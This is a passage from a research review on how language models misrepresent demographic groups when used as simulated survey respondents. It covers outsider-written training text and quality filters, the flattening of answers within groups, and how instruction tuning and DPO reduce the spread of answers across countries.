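Even these figures may be too high, because the program that identified the texts made many mistakes. Native speakers of African American Language found its features in fewer than half of the C4 texts they checked. The figures also don't measure how much Black Americans write, since speakers of African American Language often write in standard English too.

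### What the filters discard

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes filters that remove unwanted material, such as profanity, and filters that keep only text resembling sources the developers consider good. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) notes that many developers use Wikipedia, books and news articles as these sources. To see whose writing such a filter favors, the researchers collected high school newspapers and matched the schools to local demographic data. According to the summary in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), the filter modeled on GPT-3's was more likely to rate text from wealthier, larger and urban schools as high quality. This is one of the few findings about rural Americans, though it concerns their children's writing, not their opinions.

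Simple word lists can also have uneven effects. The makers of C4 removed every page that contained a word from a list of mostly obscene terms. This step removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those identified as African American Language, based on the counts Deas and colleagues give for C4 with and without it.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer automated filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with White Americans. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of quality, so a filter modeled on Wikipedia does not always disadvantage speakers of African American Language. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of everyday conversation than song lyrics or social media posts, but such transcripts are rare online. The researchers therefore suspect that the choice of sources may matter more than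 the filters.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), quality filters that compare documents with approved examples discarded between 11.2% and 44.6% of the content but left most of the harmful sentences in place. Such a filter could discard much of a group's own writing and keep hostile writing about it.

The best way to find out whose text a filter removes is to use authors' descriptions of themselves. *AboutMe* (2024) did this with the "About" pages of websites and found that quality filters removed text by people in different occupations and social roles at different rates. None of these studies tested whether the removal made a model simulate those people less accurately.

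### Who wrote the text that remains

Deas and colleagues directly estimated how much of the apparent African American Language in C4 was written by outsiders. Native speakers reviewed texts that contained features of the language and judged 51% unlikely to come from a native speaker. About 70% of those did not seem to be written by a human. The rest, about 15% of the total, included forum posts with exaggerated dialect and advertisements in which companies imitated it. Around 12% of the C4 documents that a program had labeled as African American Language shared passages with hip-hop lyrics, which insiders may well have written but which differ from ordinary speech.

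For most groups, such a count is impossible because authors rarely state who they are. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson base their argument on this omission in *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025. A blind man who writes about taxes seldom mentions that he is blind, so a model cannot learn from his text what blind people think about taxes. Text that contains the words "a blind person" is often about blind people, and its author may well be sighted. A persona prompt that uses such labels could therefore lead the model towards what outsiders say about the group.

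### Comparing models with members and outsiders

To test this, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, they compared three sets of 100 written answers. Members of the group answered as themselves, outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, and a model answered after an instruction such as "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman living in America." The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller open ones, all from 2023.

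One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Others asked for views on political topics, such as immigration or health care, where an existing survey had shown that identity matters most. A third kind asked people to judge whether a message was offensive or to rewrite it more positively.

For the main test, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings had similar numbers. For every model answer, they found the closest answer from a member and the closest from an outsider, and tested which was nearer on average. Five other measures used average distances, shared words or ratings on a five-point scale. Before comparing the texts, the researchers removed words that name the identity.

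Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity on the question about life in America. White personas were significantly closer to outsiders in 23 of them, personas with impaired vision in 18 and non-binary personas in 16. The two political questions gave 48 comparisons. Non-binary personas were closer to outsiders in 32, those with impaired vision and those from Generation Z in 27 each, women in 26 and White personas in 15. The tasks about messages showed no such effect.

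Some of the answers read like clumsy imitations. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration from the perspective of a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

The result for White personas does not fit the simple account that models misrepresent the people who write least. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest that White Americans rarely mention their race because they see it as the norm, so others write most of the text that names it. If so, how accurately a model simulates a group depends on who writes the text that names the group, and outsiders can write most of that text even when the group's members write a great deal of the web.

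In many cases, group members' answers in the experiment did not differ significantly from outsiders' answers, so a model's answers being closer to the outsiders' may mean very little. Members' and outsiders' answers differed more clearly for Black people and Black women, but these are not among the identities for which the researchers report the most consistent resemblance to outsiders. Resemblance also doesn't prove that a model learned from outsiders. People who know little about a group tend to write about it in generalities, and a model trained on little text about the group may do the same.

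A second test gives better evidence about the mechanism. The researchers replaced labels such as "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because text on the web often includes its author's name but rarely the author's race. For Black men and Black women, names often moved the models' answers closer to those of group members, though not all the way, and there were exceptions, such as Llama-2's answers for Black men. Names helped less for White personas. The test used only two names per group, and a name can also suggest someone's age or social class. Names also can't help with groups they don't reveal, such as people with impaired vision.

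Other studies differ on how closely models follow outsiders' beliefs. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) describes research on risky choices in which models matched people's expectations of others' choices more closely than people's actual choices. But in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning about other groups' beliefs led to qualitatively different stereotypes in models and humans. Models may therefore have stereotypes of their own. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's results also hint at this, since their models exaggerated the differences between identities even more than the human outsiders did.

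A model can also take an outsider's point of view when it isn't given a persona. In *InsideOut*, Wan, Chen and Chang (2025) asked five models to write interviews in which a reporter talks to local people in one of ten countries. Another model, chosen for its agreement with human raters, judged whether the reporter seemed to belong to the local culture. On average across the five models, it judged the reporter to be an outsider in 11% of interviews set in the United States, 36% in India, 47% in China, 61% in both Mexico and Zambia, and 83% in Papua New Guinea.

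The interviews set in Papua New Guinea often used words such as "tribes" and "ceremonial", while "individualism" and "inclusion" were typical of the American ones. The amount of text can't fully explain this ranking, since Mexico has a much larger presence on the web than Zambia. The study also measures a writer's point of view, and an interview could get that wrong without any effect on a simulated survey answer.

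### Too little variety within a group

The argument about outsiders concerns the content of the answers a model generates on behalf of a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also studied whether those answers vary. They use "flattening" to mean a lack of variety within a group, not a lack of differences between groups.

The researchers measured variety in 100 answers per identity and question in four ways: the share of words and word pairs that appeared in few other answers, the average difference in meaning between answers, the total variance in meaning, and how many of five answer categories occurred. The models' answers were less varied than people's, with few exceptions across models, identities and measures. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of the five categories.

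The category-based measure is the least reliable, because people classified their own answers while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers. The other three measures don't have this problem, and their results agree with those of the category-based measure.

The models' answers about being non-binary left out some of what non-binary participants said. The models often wrote about how hard it is when others ignore one's pronouns. The participants also described disagreements over who counts as non-binary, and one used both "he" and "they".

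Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 did not make its answers as varied in meaning as people's. Its share of unusual words matched people's, but only because its text had become partly nonsensical.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame training, which they argue discourages rare answers by rewarding a model for predicting the most likely text. This argument is incomplete. Suppose that in some context 70% of texts continue with one opinion and 30% with another. The usual training penalty is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the continuation that occurred.

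| Probability given to the two opinions | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.39 |

Pretraining therefore penalizes a model that ignores the less common opinion, so the variety must disappear for some other reason. The text that mentions a group by name may itself be repetitive, or later training may narrow the answers. All four models had gone through later training, so this experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The researchers suspect that later training explains why the GPT models were the least varied.

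Answers can vary little within groups but differ widely between them. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' real attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in simulated answers. This would be expected if a model had learned a few typical opinions for each political camp and little about the people who hold other opinions.

Researchers who only want a wide range of ideas, for example about how a new app could cause harm, may not need demographic labels. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared these labels with personality types, star signs and random personas written by crowd workers. All four models could produce their widest range of answers without demographic labels.

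### Does more text make a simulation more accurate?

Models are more accurate on facts about places that appear more often in their training text. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* describes one test in which models made more errors when answering questions about the economies of poorer countries, and another in which they recalled events in the United States better than events in Brazil or France. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) cites research in which models mentioned American people, places and products more often than those of any other country, even when the question was not in English.

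Knowing facts about a country is different from knowing its people's opinions. The correlation between countries' internet use and simulation accuracy could also reflect factors other than training text.

To isolate the effect of training text, researchers have to change the text and see whether the simulated answers change. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) gave models further training on the output of particular news sites, television channels or radio programs. The models' answers then predicted how the audiences of those media responded to surveys about COVID-19 and consumer confidence, more accurately for people who followed the media closely. This shows that text can reflect a group's opinions even if the group only reads or hears it. Writing by outsiders may therefore make a simulation more accurate if the group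 shares their views.

*Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) trained models to predict votes in Germany's 2017 election using survey samples that left out different kinds of voters. How well the models predicted votes depended critically on the size and make-up of the sample. But survey answers are labelled with who gave them, and web text almost never is.

The closest thing to an experiment on web text is a study by Jian and colleagues, who compared Llama-2-7B with six versions that other developers had trained further on a mix of English and one other language (Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish). To keep the comparison fair, they gave all seven models the same instruction tuning. They then used the models to simulate people in 12 countries where these are main languages.

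Average accuracy rose for speakers of every language, but the gains were uneven. The average gain for Arabic was about 1.6%, but accuracy rose by 3.4% in Morocco and 0.9% in Egypt, and fell by about 1.2% in Jordan. Accuracy also fell on some questions even when the language's average rose.

These changes are relative, so they are smaller than they may look. The chat version of Llama-2-7B had an accuracy of 0.642 in the 59-country test, so a 3.4% gain would add about 0.022 and a 1.2% loss would subtract about 0.008.

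Jian and colleagues suggest that a shared body of Arabic text may be more relevant to some countries than others. The text in FineWeb2 gives this some support. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared the topics of pages in the same language from different regions, and Arabic pages from Egypt and Morocco differed more than twice as much as pages from the region pairs they highlighted for Spanish and Portuguese. The topic labels are unreliable, though, matching the human raters' agreed label only 22% of the time.

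The comparison by Jian and colleagues shows that further training on a language can help somewhat, but not why. The reported gains are for each new version over the original on speakers of its own language. Testing the Thai version on Turks, for example, would show whether any additional training has a similar effect. The added text also mixes everything available in a language, including translations, news and official statements, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of what a population wrote from the effect of what others wrote about it.

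A better experiment would be to train several models from scratch on text collections of equal size that differ only in how much of the text members of one group wrote. A second series would vary how much outsiders wrote about the group. After giving all the models the same later training, researchers could measure each model's signed group error, spread retained and gap amplification for that group.

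No published study appears to have compared language models trained on text by different groups of people, though Jian and colleagues call for controlled training comparisons. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, researchers already used this method to vary the age, subject matter and filtering of the text. Varying who wrote the text is harder because most pages don't reveal the writer's identity, but researchers could start with self-descriptions on "About" pages and the known locations of school newspapers.

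## Comparing training stages: what instruction and preference tuning change

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot with post-training, which usually begins with instruction tuning on example instructions and responses. Preference tuning then trains the model to give responses that human or AI raters prefer. Pretraining penalizes a model for ignoring less common opinions, but later training can reward it for doing so if the goal is to predict each person's answer as accurately as possible or to please a mixed pool of raters, both of which are common goals.

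### Predicting the typical answer

Suppose a model has to name one number for each person and loses points according to the squared distance from that person's real answer. Write X for the persona and Y for the answer. The variance of the answers, which is the square of their standard deviation, has two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y|X]) + E[Var(Y|X)]

E[Y|X] is the average answer of everyone with the same persona, so Var(E[Y|X]) is the variation between personas. The other term, E[Var(Y|X)], is the average variation among people who share a persona. It can't be negative, so Var(E[Y|X]) ≤ Var(Y), with equality only if the persona fully determines the answer. The best guess under this scoring is E[Y|X], so even a perfect model loses all the variation among people who share a persona.

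Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, estimated this limit for the World Values Survey, using personas of about 60 words. A model that perfectly predicted each persona's average answer would retain 0.31 of the real spread. Differences between personas therefore account for about a tenth (0.31 squared) of the variance in people's answers.

A model scored on individual accuracy does best by giving each persona's most common answer. How this affects the spread of answers depends on whether the personas share a most common answer. The table shows two invented countries, each with two equally common personas and a yes/no question.

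| | Persona A, real "yes" | Persona B, real "yes" | Spread retained, predicting averages | Spread retained, predicting the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1 | 70% | 60% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Country 2 | 70% | 40% | 0.30 | 1.0 |

Predicting each persona's most common answer is right for 65% of people in both countries, but it distorts the difference between personas in opposite directions. In country 1, it gives everyone the same answer, which erases a 10-point difference. In country 2, it keeps the full spread of answers but widens a 30-point difference to 100 points.

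The spread in a model's answers disappears when training rewards a single best guess, or when a researcher keeps only the model's most probable answer. Ziaei attributes the loss to the usual training penalty, but that penalty, which pretraining also uses, discourages a model from ignoring less common answers.

### Learning from pooled raters

Preference tuning uses pairs of responses and a record of which one a rater preferred. A widely used method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model on these pairs directly. Suppose a share p of the choices favors response 1 over response 2. Write r₁ and r₂ for the probabilities the model gives the two responses before training, and π₁ and π₂ for the probabilities afterwards. The average penalty is

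−p × ln σ(d) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−d), with d = β × [ln(π₁/r₁) − ln(π₂/r₂)].

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The penalty is lowest when σ(d) = p, which gives

π₁/π₂ = (r₁/r₂) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Suppose the raters come from two groups. Group A prefers response 1 in 90% of comparisons, and group B prefers response 2 in 90%. If 70% of the raters belong to group A, then p = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The table shows how often a model that starts out evenly divided between the two responses ends up giving response 1.

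| Raters from group A | Choices favoring response 1 | Model gives response 1, β = 1 | Model gives response 1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| 70% | 66% | 66% | 99.9% |

The model reproduces the raters' overall split when β = 1, but at β = 0.1, the value Jian and colleagues used, it turns a two-thirds majority into near-unanimity. Preference records rarely identify the rater, so training doesn't reward the model for keeping response 2 for personas from group B.

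These figures assume that training runs until the penalty reaches its minimum, but real training usually stops earlier. Raters also judge a chatbot's replies, not survey answers, so the calculation is relevant to simulation only if their preferences carry over to the opinions a model gives under a persona prompt.

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, observed the skew towards the majority during training. They tuned two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, on preferences that conflicted because people held different opinions. They tracked how far tuning shifted each model towards favoring the preferred response over the rejected one. This shift grew for the most common opinion. For the least common opinion, it was negative and kept falling, so training moved the models away from the responses this minority preferred.

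### One model family, stage by stage

To see how each training stage changes simulated respondents, researchers need versions of the same model saved after every stage. Ziaei used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and Tulu 3, a series that the Allen Institute for AI built from it, releasing the model from each stage.

The test covered 12 countries. Five were WEIRD (Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States), and the others were Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Each persona described a real respondent's age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and involvement in community life. It also gave the person's position on the two axes of the cultural map that Abels and colleagues used.

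The models answered six questions, for a total of 10,000 person-question pairs. The questions asked how important family is, whether men make better political leaders, how much confidence people have in religious institutions and in the government, and whether homosexuality and wife-beating are ever justifiable. Ziaei always took the model's most probable answer and calculated the spread retained for each country and question separately.

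The last row of the table shows a version that Ziaei trained further on answers to 15 other questions from the same survey. Ziaei started from the preference-tuned model, not from the version in the row above.

| Training stage | Individual accuracy | Average error, in scale points | Spread retained, WEIRD countries | Spread retained, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 50.3% | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
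| Instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference tuning | 49.7% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Survey fine-tuning | 57.9% | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The gap between the two sets of countries appeared during instruction tuning. Preference tuning slightly raised the spread in both sets but barely changed the gap, which went from 0.38 to 0.37. If the raters' preferences were the main cause in this model family, the gap should have appeared or widened during preference tuning.

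Instruction tuning is the most likely cause of the drop in spread, but the prompt also changed at that step. The pretrained model cannot hold a conversation, so it received the persona and question as plain text to complete, while all later versions received them as a chat with instructions to answer as the person would. The chat format could therefore explain part of the drop. Giving the instruction-tuned model the plain-text prompt would separate the two effects.

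The pretrained model had the largest average error of the five versions, so later training did not spoil an accurate simulator. Its answers also varied about 20% more than people's. Ziaei took only the model's most probable answer, so all of this variation came from differences between the personas. Those differences can predict only a small part of the variation in people's answers. The model probably reacted too strongly to some persona details, or in ways unrelated to people's opinions.

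But the pretrained model's errors partly cancelled out. The Wasserstein distance between its answers and the real ones was 0.52 scale points, the lowest of the 16 models and versions in the study, compared with 0.71 for the instruction-tuned version and 0.55 for the survey-tuned version. For uses that depend only on the overall distribution of answers, the pretrained model was at least as good as the version that predicted individuals best, with a difference well within the margin of error.

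None of the first four versions was as accurate as giving everyone the most common answer to each question, which is right 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common answer in their own country is right 63.2% of the time, but it removes all variation within countries. Survey fine-tuning moved the model towards this country-level strategy.

### Why the survey-tuned model lost more spread in some countries

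The table shows the survey-tuned model's results by country. The last column gives the spread that would remain if a model perfectly predicted each persona's average answer.

| Country | Individual accuracy | Spread retained | Spread retained by a perfect predictor of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 53.5% | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Australia | 57.5% | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| United States | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.41 |
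| Germany | 56.9% | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Netherlands | 58.9% | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| China | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Brazil | 51.1% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Bangladesh | 62.9% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 0.11 | 0.31 |

The limit on predicting averages is similar in every country, so it can't explain this pattern. Simulated answers for the WEIRD countries retained about twice as much spread as the limit, while those for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya retained less than the limit. Ziaei concludes that the model's answers for these three countries left out differences between people that could have been predicted from their personas.

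A model that predicts the most common answer could produce the same pattern even if it used all the information that would improve its accuracy. If nearly all Nigerian personas have the same most common answer, the model is most accurate when it gives that answer to all of them, as in country 1 of the earlier example. The accuracy figures partly support this explanation. In all four countries where the model was right more than 60% of the time, it retained a third of the spread or less. Kenya doesn't fit, because accuracy was low there but the spread was still small.

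To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to calculate the spread that remains in each country when every persona is given its own most common answer. If Nigeria's figure were also near 0.11, the model would be doing what its training rewarded. If it were much higher, the model would be missing differences among Nigerians that it captures among Australians. Ziaei suggests that a shortage of text from non-WEIRD countries may contribute, but did not measure this.

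The usual scores, average error and accuracy, would not reveal the problem. Average error was similar in the two sets of countries for nearly all the post-trained models. The survey-tuned model was slightly more accurate outside the WEIRD countries (59.5% compared with 55.8%), but its distributions there were further from the real ones (a Wasserstein distance of 0.65 compared with 0.40).

### One answer for 1,544 people

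The largest loss of spread was on a question about whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The survey-tuned model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents in the 11 countries where the survey asked it. This was correct for 79% of them, but the real average was 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria, and the standard deviation among Kenyans was 2.95.

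Ziaei thinks that the model learned the socially desirable answer and that preference tuning reinforced it. But a model that gave the most common answer would behave the same way, since 1 is the most common answer overall. The survey training alone probably doesn't explain this behavior. GPT-4o, which Ziaei did not train on survey data, also gave a single answer throughout, while Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model from another family, kept the full spread on this question (1.02) after the same kind of survey training.

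Ziaei found that raising the temperature restored little of the spread in either survey-tuned model. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the Tulu model's answers, and its spread retained rose from 0.50 to 0.51. The Qwen model's spread retained rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but its Wasserstein distance did not improve.

DPO's formula may explain this. In Ziaei's survey training, the preferred response was a person's own answer and the rejected response was a different answer given by someone else, with β set to 0.05. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain persona answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. If the model started evenly divided and training minimized the loss, it would answer yes more than 99.9% of the time. A temperature of 1 would leave those probabilities unchanged, and restoring the 60–40 split would require a temperature of 20.

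The temperature test covers only these two survey-tuned models, so it doesn't show whether changing the temperature also fails to recover the spread lost at instruction tuning. Ziaei did not try temperatures above 1. Abels and colleagues' temperature calibration recovered much of the spread in models without this survey training.

Asking GPT-4o for a distribution of answers had a much larger effect. Ziaei had it state a probability for every option, then drew one answer per person from those probabilities. On the wife-beating question, the spread retained rose from 0 to 1.02. GPT-4o's probabilities could therefore reflect disagreement among people, even though it gave the same answer for every person when asked for only one.

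Over all six questions, however, the spread rose from 0.77 to 1.32 in WEIRD countries and from 0.49 to 1.35 elsewhere. This closed the gap between the two groups but made the spread too wide in both. On the importance of family, where people largely agree, simulated answers varied twice as much as real ones.

Accuracy also fell from 51.2% to 39.5%, though part of that fall is unavoidable. If 79% of people give one answer and the rest give another, a model that always chooses the common answer is right 79% of the time, while a model that draws answers at random from the correct distribution is right only 67% of the time.

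Reinforcement learning failed to restore the spread for a related reason. A reward based on real frequencies can still favor near-unanimity if it scores one answer at a time. Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B with a reward for each answer equal to its frequency among real respondents, divided by the frequency of the most common answer. With a 60–40 split, the common answer earns 1 and the other earns 0.67. A model that reproduces the split therefore earns 0.87 on average, while one that always gives the common answer earns 1. The spread retained fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

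Mixing models helped only partly. When Ziaei sent 5% of the survey-tuned Tulu model's questions to the untuned Qwen model, the spread retained rose from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to 0.36 in Nigeria. Some of that added variation is probably noise, because the Qwen model was the least accurate in the study. Its answer to the wife-beating question, for example, was right for only 18.5% of people.

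### Does the pattern hold in other models?

Ziaei also tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4. These companies do not release a version for each training stage, so Ziaei could test only the final models. Outside the Qwen family, every post-trained model retained more spread in WEIRD countries than elsewhere, by 0.20 to 0.43.

Qwen 3.5 9B was the exception. Its gap was at most 0.08 before survey training and disappeared after supervised training on survey answers, when the model retained 0.68 in both sets of countries. Post-training therefore doesn't always produce a large gap. But this is one small model, and its result doesn't show that Qwen models are fair to all countries. The older and larger Qwen2.5-72B had the most unequal accuracy of the nine models that Jian and colleagues compared across 59 countries.

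Another limitation is that two of the six questions, on male political leaders and homosexuality, also helped determine the value labels in the personas. Leaving these two out did not change the main pattern, and the survey-tuned model retained even less of the spread (0.43, down from 0.50). The prompts were also all in English.

Concern about how post-training affects different populations predates this study. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that base models and tuned models resembled different groups of Americans in their default answers. In 2024, Ryan, Held and Yang studied the effects of alignment, meaning post-training intended to make a model behave as people want. Jian and colleagues cite the 2024 study as evidence that alignment can introduce or intensify cultural biases.

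Jian and colleagues then tested preference tuning directly. They trained each of five instruction-tuned models in four ways, combining DPO or GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method) with preferences from human raters or GPT. They measured accuracy and inequality as in their 59-country comparison. The table shows the three models that also appeared in that comparison.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after, four runs | Inequality before | Inequality after, four runs |
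|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.533–0.579 | 0.036 | 0.037–0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.502–0.512 | 0.053 | 0.050–0.069 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.511–0.529 | 0.045 | 0.044–0.065 |

Accuracy fell in all 12 runs, and inequality rose in ten. Dividing by a lower average accuracy explains some of the rise, but not all. With DPO, the difference between Qwen2.5-7B's best and worst countries grew from 0.102 to between 0.155 and 0.158. Preference tuning can therefore widen gaps between countries, though it left the gap in Tulu's spread unchanged. Accuracy and equality also did not improve consistently in a second test, on the ISSP.

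The two studies aren't directly comparable. Ziaei measured the spread of single answers, while Jian and colleagues compared whole probability distributions, so their accuracy score can fall without any loss of spread. All of Jian and colleagues' runs also began after instruction tuning, so they can't show whether that stage creates a gap in other model families.

Starting from the same two instruction-tuned Llama models, the DPO runs reached accuracies of 0.72 to 0.83, while the GRPO runs reached only 0.54 to 0.63. Across all five models, training on human preferences gave higher accuracy than training on GPT's in eight of the ten direct comparisons, usually by two percentage points or less. It did not consistently make accuracy more equal across groups.

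### Exaggerated political parties

A model that gives each group its most typical answer should exaggerate the differences between groups whose typical answers diverge, as those of American political parties often do. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared three sets of answers to questions from the American National Election Studies: the positions Democrats and Republicans stated for themselves, where people thought each party stood, and where six language models placed each party on the same scales.

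They summarized the exaggeration with a number, γ:

guess for Republicans = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

A γ of 0 means no exaggeration. The average γ across the questions was 0.44 for people's guesses, 0.89 for GPT-4 and 1.66 for both GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro. If Democrats averaged 3.5 on a seven-point scale and Republicans averaged 4.5, people would put the Republican average at about 4.9, GPT-4 would put it at 5.4 and GPT-3.5 would put it at 6.2.

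The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guessers, because they were asked where the parties stand, and a party can be more extreme than its average supporter. But people and models answered the same questions, so this doesn't explain why the models exaggerated more than people did.

Jeoung and colleagues don't compare training stages in their main results, but they call for research into whether preference data or training rewards contribute to the exaggeration. The exaggeration depends at least partly on the prompt. When GPT-4 was given an explanation of this kind of stereotyping and revised its answers, its score on another of their measures of exaggeration fell from 115 to 25, compared with 18 for real survey answers.

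### Changing who rates and how ratings count

Preference tuning depends on who the raters are, but public preference datasets rarely record this. PRISM is an exception because it includes raters' demographic details. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used it in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* to test a remedy based on sortition, the method of random selection with quotas that organizers use to choose members of citizens' assemblies.

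The quotas matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that met them had only 145 of the 1,394 raters, which shows how much the pool differed from the US population. This panel matched US adults on those traits but not on location, since only 56 of its members were in the PRISM group located in the United States.

Sana and colleagues trained one model only on the panel's preferences. For another, they kept all the raters but gave each a weight equal to their chance of selection, sᵢ. If Lᵢ is the average training penalty on rater i's comparisons and k is the size of the panel, the weighted penalty is

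(1/k) × Σ sᵢLᵢ.

This equals the average penalty over all the panels the lottery could draw. Within each panel, everyone counts equally, no matter how many comparisons they made.

The researchers evaluated versions of Llama-3.1-8B against a set of 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults helped write. GPT-5.2 ranked the models' replies to 3,000 questions by how well they followed the principles. The panel-trained model beat the model trained on all raters without weights in 61.8% of comparisons, but the weighted model beat that unweighted model in only 52.0%.

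That difference makes it doubtful that a representative panel was the main reason for the gain. The weighted model had the same training goal as an average panel, so it should have gained about as much. This panel may have happened to suit the principles, or training repeatedly on a smaller set of comparisons may have helped. To check the second possibility, the researchers trained the panel model for fewer steps, and its lead shrank only slightly. The baseline also gave more influence to raters who made more comparisons, so equal weight per person could account for part of either gain.

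Using representative raters can change which group is the majority, but DPO still exaggerates any majority that remains. In the earlier example, suppose the population is evenly split between groups A and B, but 70% of the raters come from A. Weighting the raters correctly would bring the model back from 99.9% to 50%. If 70% of the population belongs to A, however, a perfectly representative panel would still produce 99.9%.

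Yao and colleagues address that problem by separating what people think from how a reply expresses it. Their model first chooses an opinion b in response to a question x and then writes a reply y that expresses it:

P(y given x) = Σ P(b given x) × P(y given b and x), summed over all opinions.

One part of the training penalty pushes the probability of each opinion towards its real share in the group. The other applies DPO only after the model has chosen an opinion, so raters who disagree no longer pull the same reply in opposite directions. In the 70–30 example, the model would learn the real split directly, and preference tuning would only affect how well it expresses each side.

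The test used dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written from real survey answers in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. During training, ordinary DPO increased the distance between the opinions the model expressed and those of the group, while the new method reduced it. But the new method requires survey data on how common each opinion is in the group, and those data may be scarce for the populations that models simulate worst.

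## How unequal error changes the weight of each group's views

An AI representative can use different words from the person it stands for, as long as the vote or negotiation has the same result as if that person had taken part. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define this idea formally in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*.

They use the word mechanism for any procedure that turns people's contributions into a decision, such as a ballot or a mediated discussion. A participant's payoff is how much they like the outcome. Simulated participants represent the real ones if expected payoffs stay the same under every mechanism considered. The departure from this ideal is the largest value of

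L(expected payoffs with real participants, expected payoffs with simulated participants)

over all those mechanisms and payoff functions, where L is a measure of difference. Identical behavior always passes this test, but it is more than the test requires. If writing style has no effect on the decision, for example, a representative can write in a different style.

Jarrett and colleagues tested language models as substitutes for members of groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom who discussed political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticized the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers trained other models to write the critiques in the participants' place and had a separate model compare the resulting statements with those based on the real critiques. The weakest simulated critic fell 13% short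 of the real critiques when it replaced one person, and 30% short when it replaced the whole group. The drafting model tended to disregard outlying critiques, which probably explains why replacing one person with a poor simulation did little harm.

The best trained models reduced payoffs little or not at all. But another model estimated those payoffs, and the researchers averaged them over the people replaced, so a loss confined to one group could go unnoticed. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulations, not as substitutes for people in real decisions.

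Tests in which a model replaces one person at a time can miss errors that matter when it replaces many people, because a single wrong ballot rarely changes an election. The result can change when the model makes the same error in thousands of ballots from one group.

### Effective weight

The following calculation is new and does not come from any of the studies. It shows how much influence a group keeps when a model simulates its members inaccurately.

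Suppose a group makes up a share w of the population, and a share θ of its members support a proposal. Let d be the level of support in the model's default answer. The group's simulated support lies somewhere between the two:

(1 − λ)θ + λd.

If λ is 0, the simulation of the group is exact. If λ is 1, the group gets the default answer whatever its members think. Adding up all groups gives the simulated total:

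Σ w(1 − λ)θ + d × Σ wλ.

A group with weight w in the real total has an effective weight of w(1 − λ) in the simulated total, where λ is the weight of the default answer in the group's simulated support. If the group's real support rose by 10 points, the real total would rise by 10w points, but the simulated total would rise by only 10w(1 − λ) points. The remaining weight, Σ wλ across all groups, goes to the default answer.

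| | Share of population | λ | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Smaller group | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Default answer | – | – | 0.22 |

In this example, the default answer has more influence on the result than the smaller group, which is 30% of the population. That group has only 19% of the weight that doesn't go to the default answer.

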